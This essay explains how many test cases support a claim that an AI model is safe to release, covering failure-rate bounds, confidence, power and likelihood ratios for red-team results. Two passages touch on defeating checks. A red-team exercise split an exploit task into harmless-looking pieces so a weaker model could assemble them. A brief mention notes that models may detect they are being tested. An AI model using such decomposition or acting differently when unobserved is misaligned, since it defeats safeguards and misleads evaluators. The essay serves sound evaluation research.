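# How many test cases justify a claim that an AI model is safe to release

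## What a release claim says and what a test observes

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff run the model on a set of prepared prompts and tasks, count how often the result is harmful, and use the count as evidence for or against release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight widely used sets and found between 250 and 2,100 prompts in each, while a popular model may answer millions of requests in a day. Concluding from so few prompts that the model will behave well on millions of requests is a statistical inference, like those drug regulators make from clinical trials, and it can fail even when the count is correct.

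A hypothetical developer tests a new model on 2,000 prompts and finds no harmful output. Its rules allow release only if the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (0.1%). After release, the model will handle one million conversations a day. If each test prompt counts as one conversation, the model will handle as many conversations as the whole test in under three minutes. What can the developer now claim?

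"It passed" could mean that nobody saw a failure, that the failure rate is below 0.1%, that the model is safer than its predecessor, or that the model cannot produce the harmful output at all. Each claim needs different evidence. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, recommends asking of any AI safety test what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In one of her examples, a model spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol, but this does not show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

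### How tests enter a release decision

Large developers report their tests in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages and also gives the company's reasons for deploying the model. Some of the tests have a threshold, a score above which the company treats the result as a warning. The threshold is 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic still released the model, with the protections it applies to any model that might help a person with basic training make a known weapon.

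For novel weapons, Anthropic relies on judgement across many tests and expert exercises. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next version of the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons either, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Until a developer names a number, nobody can work out how many test cases the decision needs. Official guidance does not yet fill this gap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and the best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

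Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, though outside testers' findings also feed into its launch decisions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its own risk assessments. OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. All of this outside testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out.

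Companies such as banks and news sites make many release decisions when they put another company's model into their own products. They cannot assume that the developer's test results apply to those products. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single requests that were harmful or plainly broke its usage policy. Through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives the model), 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, with its own system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The model therefore failed about eleven times as often without the system prompt. Neither figure measures the failure rate for a bank that writes its own system prompt.

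### The terms

A *test case* is one prompt or task given to the model, with a rule for deciding whether the result is a failure. For example, the prompt might ask for help forging a prescription, and the rule might count any usable instruction as a failure. The *failure rate* is the probability that a case drawn from a stated population of cases ends in a failure. If 300 of a million conversations ended in harm, the failure rate for that population would be 0.03%. A model has many failure rates, one for each population of cases. Fable 5.1's 5.33% on the API is its rate among harmful requests, and its rate among all requests is presumably far lower.

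The *limit* is the highest failure rate acceptable for release. Even a limit of 0.1% would allow 1,000 harmful conversations a day from a model that handles a million conversations daily.

Test cases come from a *test distribution*, the population of prompts that the testers write or sample, and real requests come from the *deployment distribution*. The invented developer's test prompts might all be in English and typed by its own staff, while the million daily conversations include dozens of languages and some determined attackers. Even if the two distributions match, a model's score on the test questions may differ from its score on the broader population of similar questions, which is the population a release decision concerns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which Executive Gov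 summarises as performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate for that broader population.

Test cases are *independent draws* if, once the failure rate is known, the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Picking 2,000 conversations at random from a month of logs comes close, but writing 20 requests and rewording each a hundred times does not. The *upper bound* is the highest failure rate compatible with the test result at a stated confidence. For 2,000 independent cases with no failures, it is about 0.15% at 95% confidence, which is above the developer's limit.

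### Four meanings of "it passed"

**"No failure was seen"** is a claim about 2,000 past answers, and the evidence for it is the record of prompts, answers and grades. System cards contain many such results. On claude.ai, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 100% on single requests that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic prints that score without a margin of error, although a perfect score is also subject to sampling error. In the same table, an older model's 99.82% has a margin of 0.11 points.

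A model that passes every test may still fail on the same prompts later, because its answers vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 paper, measured this variation on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 runs per prompt with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters an answer). It reports that a single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 on about 7.5% of prompts.

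**The failure rate is below the limit.** This is a prediction about cases nobody has tried. It needs a count of failures among cases from a stated population, a limit the developer chose before seeing the results, and a confidence level. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, starts from the required failure probability and calculates how many randomly chosen cases it takes to demonstrate it. The invented developer started instead from the 2,000 prompts it had, which are too few to support its limit of 0.1%. If its cases were independent and representative, it can claim only a failure rate below about 0.15%, or 1,500 harmful conversations a day.

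**The model is safer than its predecessor.** To support this claim, the developer needs results for both models on the same cases, under the same grading rule, and enough failures to tell the models apart. If the old model also passed all 2,000 prompts, the test gives no basis for ranking the two. If the old model failed three times, the evidence is still weak, because even if the two models were equally prone to failure, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three failures came from the old one.

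Developers often rely on comparisons with earlier models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" on safeguards and harmlessness, and the Fable 5.1 card reports 94.67% for that model and 97.09% for the earlier Mythos 5. Neither comparison shows whether a failure rate is below a given limit. A model can be unfit for release even if it improves on a bad predecessor, and a slight decline from a very good one can be acceptable.

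**The model cannot produce the failure.** This claim covers every possible prompt, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs a proof. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical statement about the network, can establish a property absolutely, while a statistical certificate gives only a probabilistic approximation. Adding test cases does not turn a statistical certificate into a proof. Kaur adds that one reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it, but when failures are rare, a test that finds no failures is almost as likely with a model that can fail as with one that cannot.

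A report that testers "could not produce" a harmful output means little without a description of what they tried, as outside tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards show. One firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and could not obtain any output that an attacker could turn into a weapon. In a separate exercise, testers split the work into harmless-looking pieces, hid the overall aim from Fable 5.1, and had a weaker model put the pieces together. Four of the ten sessions ended with a working exploit. Anthropic stresses that the second model supplied the critical steps in every case and expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, so the result does not count heavily against Fable 5.1.

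Under the framework described in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic once committed to demonstrating that certain dangerous capabilities were absent from a model or, failing that, acting as if they were present. The fallback is important because it covers cases where tests find no dangerous capabilities but don't provide enough evidence that they are absent.

### Errors, power and confidence

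Suppose the developer uses the simplest rule, a zero-failure test, and releases the model only if none of the 2,000 cases fails. This rule can produce a *false pass*, in which a model passes with a failure rate above the limit, or a *false fail*, in which a model fails with a rate below the limit. A model that fails in 0.12% of conversations, or 1,200 a day, would pass about 9% of the time, while a model with a rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail the test about 63% of the time. Statisticians classify such errors as type 1 and type 2, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* sets an acceptable probability for each before calculating the number of cases. Once the number of cases is fixed, a stricter pass rule reduces false passes but increases false fails.

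*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has 22.6% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, so a developer who had achieved that improvement would miss it more than three times in four. The same 520 prompts can still put a useful ceiling on one model's failure rate, which is easier than comparing two models.

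The *confidence level* describes the method that produces a bound. At 95% confidence, if a tester repeated the whole test many times with fresh independent cases, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be no lower than the true failure rate. Most people instead read it as a 95% probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.15%. Specialists make this mistake too. For example, *Bounding the Black Box* describes the remaining probability as the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold.

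Suppose 1,000 developers each have a model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, and each tests it on their own 2,000 fresh cases. About 18 of them will see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.15%. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, since 18 errors in 1,000 is well under 5%, but the bound is wrong for every developer with a clean result. Calculating the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below the limit also requires knowing, or assuming, how common good and bad models were before the test. The 0.15% bound refers to failures per conversation, while the 95% refers to how often such bounds are correct.

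### What a simple bound takes for granted

The confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of cases. The 0.15% figure depends on four assumptions, and a developer can violate any of them without noticing.

The cases have to be independent. Kaur notes that test writers often paraphrase a modest number of templates. A model that handles one paraphrase well will probably handle others from the same template well too, so two thousand such prompts provide less information than two thousand independent ones.

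The grading has to be correct, because overlooking a single failure can turn a fail into a pass on a test that allows no failures. Graders also err by marking acceptable answers as failures. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test conservatively, and flagged many answers about illegal substances that discouraged use but still contained procedural detail.

The developer has to choose the test cases, their number, and the rule for counting failures before testing begins. If the staff find a failure, retrain the model on it, and run the same 2,000 prompts again, a clean result on the second run is much weaker evidence than a clean result on new prompts. The best result from several tests is also much weaker evidence if the developer reports only that one.

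The test cases also have to resemble the requests that users make. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the harm comes from requests that testers almost never sample but users make constantly. A clean test then places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, however many cases it contains. Axios reports a related problem, which is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Evaluators then have to work out how it would behave when it detects no monitoring.

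## How many failure-free cases bound a failure rate

The 0.15% bound for 2,000 clean cases comes from the probability that a model gets through all of them without a failure. If the model's failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would get through 2,000 cases cleanly 13.5% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.15%, this happens only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates it happens even less often.

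The upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.1497% for 2,000 cases.

### The rule of three

The bound is easy to estimate in one's head. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 cases, it gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

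The rule of three works well above about 30 cases but slightly overstates the bound with fewer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, checked an evaluator for false alarms on 20 components and found none. The exact upper bound is 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of three. The evaluator passed because the protocol had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but the paper notes that it could still raise false alarms.

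The hypothetical developer's bound still allows about 1,500 harmful conversations a day, though the true number could be ten or none. The developer could use the same test to support its 0.1% limit if it accepted less confidence. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would get through all 2,000 cases without a failure 13.5% of the time, so 2,000 clean cases support the claim "below 0.1%" at about 86% confidence. That may be enough for some kinds of harm, but the developer should choose the confidence level before it sees the result.

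The same equation gives the number of cases a limit requires: divide ln 0.05 by ln(1 − p) and round up.

| Limit | Failure-free cases needed at 95% confidence | Failures a day at the limit, with one million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

The developer was 995 cases short. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many cases, and even the 300,000 prompts in the last row can't rule out ten harmful conversations a day. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes the same difficulty in conventional software. When a fault affects one input in 10,000, testers may need many thousands of runs to see it even once, and many more to estimate its rate. Some methods need fewer samples, but they require further assumptions or knowledge of where failures occur.

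The bound also matters within a single conversation, because a user who wants a harmful answer can try again. If each attempt succeeded with probability 0.15%, independently of the others, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 14% of the time. When a task has several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress is lost when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that fails all ten test runs at each of four stages of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps the stages it has already passed, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to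 succeed at a stage in real use than it was in the test.

### When some cases fail

If one of the 2,000 cases fails, the developer again needs an upper bound on the true failure rate. The observed rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, but a model with a true rate well above 0.1% could easily fail only once in 2,000 cases.

The reasoning is the same as for a clean result. The upper bound is now the failure rate at which one failure *or fewer* would have a probability of 5%. There are two ways to get such a result, no failures or exactly one, so the equation has two terms:

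(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For k failures, the equation has k + 1 terms. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call the result the Clopper-Pearson or exact bound. It equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Beta distributions are a standard family of probability distributions over the values from 0 to 1, and ordinary statistical software can compute the bound in one line.

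With one failure in 2,000 cases, the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.24%. Two failures raise it to 0.31% and three to 0.39%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the developer needs about 4,740 cases with one failure, or about 6,300 with two.

A published result shows how wide the uncertainty can be. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, reports that four of 328 test prompts drew a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%. Kaur's exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the highest rate compatible with the test is more than nine times the lowest. (This interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes its upper end somewhat higher than a one-sided bound.)

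If the cases are independent, the exact bound achieves its stated confidence for every number of cases and every true failure rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason in a proposed acceptance test for control software that a customer can run but not inspect, such as a program that adjusts a mobile network's antennas. The customer runs the software through many simulated episodes, counts the failures, and accepts the software only if the exact upper bound on the failure rate is at or below the limit. The customer resets the simulator to a new random state before each episode to keep the episodes independent. Chatbot testers have no equally simple reset, because prompts can resemble one another.

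### Why the usual margin of error breaks down

Most published margins of error come from a different formula, the normal approximation, which gives the range r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of independent results follows a bell curve more closely as the number of results grows.

When no case fails, r is zero, so the expression under the square root and the margin of error are also zero. The formula then puts the failure rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty, whether the test had five cases or 2,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the margin is also zero when a model gets every question right. Anthropic reported such a score, 100%, for Fable 5.1 without a margin of error. In medical research, *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) had already noted that the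 common approximate methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events, and that such studies often report no interval.

The formula is still unreliable when there are only a few failures. With one failure in 2,000 cases, the one-sided version, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives an upper bound of 0.13%, which is lower than the exact bound of 0.15% for *no* failures. The two-sided interval is no better, since its lower end is negative when there are one, two or three failures.

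Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn at random between 0% and 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The approximation needs a reasonable number of failures as well as many cases, so the paper's view that it is adequate for tests with thousands of questions is too generous for release tests. A model at the 0.1% limit would fail only about two of 2,000 cases, and the simulation included very few models that close to perfect.

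Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an improved approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. They advise against the exact interval because it is usually wider than necessary. This advice suits someone who wants intervals that are right 95% of the time on average across models of every quality. For a developer with a fixed limit of 0.1%, the one-sided Wilson bound would require 2,703 clean cases, nearly 300 fewer than the exact bound, but a model exactly at the limit would then pass 6.7% of the time. If the developer has promised to keep that probability to 5%, it should use the exact bound and run the extra cases.

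A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k failures in n cases, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its 95th percentile equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for the same test with one more clean case. For 2,000 clean cases, the Bayesian bound is 0.1496% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.1497%, a difference of no practical importance.

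Unlike the exact bound, the Bayesian bound supports saying that there is a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.15%, but only for someone who accepts the prior. A uniform prior is an odd description of a modern AI model because it implies that, before the test, the model had a 99.9% chance of exceeding the 0.1% limit, and that a failure rate between 50% and 51% was as likely as one below 1%.

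Other priors meant to assume nothing can lead to a different decision. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With this prior, the developer's 2,000 clean cases give an upper bound of 0.096%, just under the limit, which would permit a release that the earlier "neutral" prior would block. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior that expresses what people actually know. Using that knowledge well requires measuring how much a clean result should change it, which a likelihood ratio does.

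### Good models that fail the test

Suppose the developer writes another 995 prompts to reach the required 2,995 cases, and releases the model only if none of them fails. A model at the limit now passes 5% of the time, as intended. But a model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time, even though it is acceptable. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a failure rate of about 0.0017%, about one-sixtieth of the limit.

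Requiring more confidence makes a good model more likely to fail the test. At 99% confidence, a zero-failure test for the same limit needs 4,603 cases, and the model with a 0.05% failure rate passes only 10% of the time. Adding cases to a zero-failure test reduces false passes but increases false fails, because each added case gives any model another chance to fail.

To reduce both errors, the developer can enlarge the test and allow a few failures. They set the maximum number of failures in advance, then find how many cases keep the false-pass probability at 5% for a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. The following table lists rules set this way for a limit of 0.1%.

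| Failures the rule tolerates | Cases needed (rounded after the first row) | Model at 0.05% passes | Model at 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |

A rule that tolerates twelve failures is as strict as the zero-failure rule towards a model whose failure rate is at the limit. It is much less likely to fail a good model, because a large test can distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, but it needs more than six times as many cases. How many cases the developer should run depends on how good it expects its model to be. If the true rate is probably near 0.01%, tolerating one or two failures removes most of the false fails. If the true rate is only half the limit, the model has close to a 50% chance of failing even with 10,000 cases.

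The developer must choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 cases with no failures, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 cases, hoping to see no more. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, although each rule on its own would pass it 5% of the time.

A rule that allows some failures also makes sense only where the developer can accept a single failure. If the model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent in one test case, few people would release it, even if the rule allowed two failures. The developer will want to investigate any failure this severe, whatever the upper bound on the failure rate.

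### How far public test sets reach

Kaur applied the zero-failure formula to publicly available safety test sets to calculate how often an unsafe model would show no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through all 313 StrongREJECT prompts without failing 73% of the time, all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and all 2,100 prompts in the largest set 12% of the time. If 0.1% is the lowest unacceptable rate, these are the probabilities of wrongly passing a model that fails at that rate, and all are well above the usual 5% limit.

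Kaur assumed the failure rates in these calculations and did not measure them on any model. The formula uses only the number of prompts in a test set, so the percentages don't reflect how well the prompts were written. The sets also count different kinds of failure. The 2,100-prompt set is a Chinese-language part of SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. A model that answers all of them correctly might still write something harmful when a user asks. XSTest, with 250 prompts, uses harmless requests to test whether a model refuses too often.

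The test sets are much better at detecting common failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, AdvBench would show no failures only 0.5% of the time, and seven of the eight sets in the audit have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a 1% limit. If the true rate is 0.01%, AdvBench would show no failures 95% of the time and the largest set 81% of the time. A failure-free result on AdvBench's 520 prompts still supports an upper bound of 0.57%, or one failure in about 174 prompts. Kaur recommends that developers publish this bound instead of only saying that they saw no harmful output.

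### Earlier answers in medicine and software

Medicine faced this problem first. In 1983, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, explained what a study can conclude when the event it looks for never occurs. Kaur's calculations apply their result. In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, reminded surgeons of the rule of three. Endoscopic surgery, which works through small openings with a camera, was spreading quickly, and according to the paper, surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. By the rule of three, a surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

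Engineers of safety-critical software faced much stricter limits. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

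Under the rule of three, a limit of one failure in a billion runs requires three billion runs without a failure. At one million conversations a day, the invented model would take more than eight years to accumulate them. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years.

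In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* did the calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

Engineers could not avoid long testing by fixing each fault as it appeared. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long period of failure-free operation. They also found that each improvement in reliability took longer to achieve as testing went on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

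The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could demonstrate one with enough confidence, and asked for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that such practice provides far less assurance than the risk calls for. British nuclear guidelines did set a limit. Safety analyses could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

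AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers of 1993 because they can run many copies of a model at once. A company that can serve one million conversations a day can generate answers to 300,000 test prompts in about seven hours with the same computing capacity. Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had already made much longer tests feasible for conventional software. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But they argued that as tests grow longer, the number of runs begins to matter less than other doubts, above all whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure that judges each output can be trusted. For an AI model, that procedure is the grader, which would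 have to judge all 300,000 answers.

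## How strongly a clean result should change a decision

Besides the upper bound of 0.15%, the developer's release decision depends on how likely it seemed before testing that the model was dangerous, and on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back an acceptable one. A clean result from a company whose last ten models proved safe in use deserves more trust than the same result from a company whose last ten did not. The developer can also accept more risk of rude replies than of poison recipes.

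### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Kaur compares two possible failure rates, a dangerous rate p1 and an acceptable rate p0, to work out how far a test result should change a belief. The *prior odds* are the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous rate, divided by the probability that it has the acceptable one. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely has prior odds of 1, and someone who gives the dangerous rate a 10% chance has prior odds of 1/9.

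The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result if the model has the dangerous rate, divided by its probability if the model has the acceptable rate. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Since a model with failure rate p gets through n independent cases cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n, the ratio for a clean result is

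[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

Kaur applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, with a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. A model with the dangerous rate passes every prompt 59% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate does so 77% of the time. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the model has the acceptable rate. Someone who gave the dangerous rate a 50% chance before the test would give it a 44% chance after a clean result.

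The hypothetical developer's 2,000 clean cases give a ratio of 0.37, which would lower the same person's estimate from 50% to 27%. When both failure rates are small, the ratio depends almost entirely on how many more failures the dangerous model produces on average. In 2,000 cases, it produces an average of two failures and the other model produces one. If the rates were ten times lower, at 0.01% and 0.005%, the difference would shrink to a tenth of a failure and the ratio would be 0.90.

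### What the two errors cost

Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most 1/L. The clean result therefore has to bring the likelihood ratio down to

1/(L × prior odds)

or lower. Kaur works through the case of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers a wrong release 100 times as costly as a needless delay. The ratio must then be 0.01 or less. If the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one, this takes 915 clean cases for a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the public test sets in Kaur's audit, with 2,100 prompts, meets only the first requirement.

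The number of clean cases needed to justify release depends on the starting belief. The table shows how much, using the same formula with a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%.

| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a needless delay | 10% prior chance of danger | 50% prior chance | 90% prior chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 211 | 4,602 | 8,993 |
| 100 times | 4,813 | 9,204 | 13,595 |
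| 1,000 times | 9,414 | 13,806 | 18,197 |

The developer's 2,000 cases are enough only in the top left cell. But a developer who is confident that the model is safe can reduce the requirement to almost nothing. With a relative cost of 100 and a 1% prior chance of danger, 21 clean cases are enough, and with a slightly lower prior chance the rule permits release without any testing.

Drug regulators face a similar trade-off. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* uses data on the burden of each disease to calculate what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise expected harm. The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and below the standard 2.5% for prostate cancer. AI developers have no comparable data. They also bear most of the losses from a delay themselves, while much of the harm from a wrong release falls on other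 people. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on every test result and still choose different values of L.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent cases and an acceptable failure rate half the dangerous one, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is dangerous if the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%. Rescoring or summarising the same answers cannot raise the ceiling. A stricter grading rule can, because it counts more answers as failures. But if the extra failures are borderline, the result is weaker evidence about severe failures. For failures this rare, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

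### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of n cases fails, the likelihood ratio is

(p1/p0) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n − 1)

The first factor raises the odds of danger because the dangerous model is more likely to fail on any given case, and the second lowers them because all the other cases were clean. For 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so one failure raises the odds by 54%. That is stronger evidence than a result with no failures, which would have lowered the odds by 23%.

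When the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the order reverses. A clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by almost 14, and a single failure also lowers them, by a factor of nearly 7. The dangerous model would average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts and the acceptable one 2.6, so a single failure is closer to what the acceptable model would produce. Kaur describes the clean result here as carrying 1.4 times the evidence of one failure on a logarithmic scale, but both results favour the acceptable rate.

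With 520 prompts, one failure is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result is of safety only if the dangerous rate is below about 0.13%. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, one failure is still evidence of danger, but weaker than a clean result's evidence of safety. Above 0.27%, one failure is weak evidence of safety. Both thresholds fall in proportion as the test grows, to about 0.035% and 0.07% for the developer's 2,000 cases. At a dangerous rate of 0.1%, one failure in those 2,000 cases therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.74, which slightly favours the acceptable rate of 0.05%. The same failure raises the exact upper bound on the failure rate to 0.24%, which would block release under the developer's rule. These results are compatible because the bound covers every failure rate that could have produced the result, while the ratio compares only two. Two failures would give a ratio of 1.47,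 which favours the dangerous rate.

All these ratios concern how often a model fails. If the testing procedure reports a false alarm 1% of the time, one reproduced failure also multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output at all by about 100. Kaur warns against comparing that 100 with the 0.77 for a clean result, because the 0.77 concerns how often the model fails rather than whether it can.

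### What a clean red-team campaign is worth

In red teaming, testers search for failures instead of working through a fixed list, and they adapt each attempt to the model's last answer, so a hundred attempts are not a hundred independent cases. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. For a second trial, a different tester, or an automated tester with a new random seed, must start again with no knowledge of the first campaign. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting the prompts within a campaign as separate trials.

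Two probabilities determine how much evidence a clean test campaign provides. Let q1 be the probability that testing finds a failure in a dangerous model, and q0 the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. If testing finds no failures, the likelihood ratio for dangerous versus acceptable is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. An ordinary test would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. Three independent clean campaigns would satisfy the regulator who required a ratio of 0.01.

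If the procedure instead succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.67. Even five clean campaigns are weaker evidence than one from the more discriminating procedure. Finding a failure is also weak evidence, because it raises the odds by only 6%. Both procedures succeed against 90% of dangerous models, so a reader cannot distinguish them from a report that gives only that figure. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula.

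To estimate q1, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the failure. To weigh the evidence from the 6,700 prompts that 10a Labs sent to Fable 5.1, a reader would need to know how often the same testers succeed against a model without Fable's safeguards. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate.

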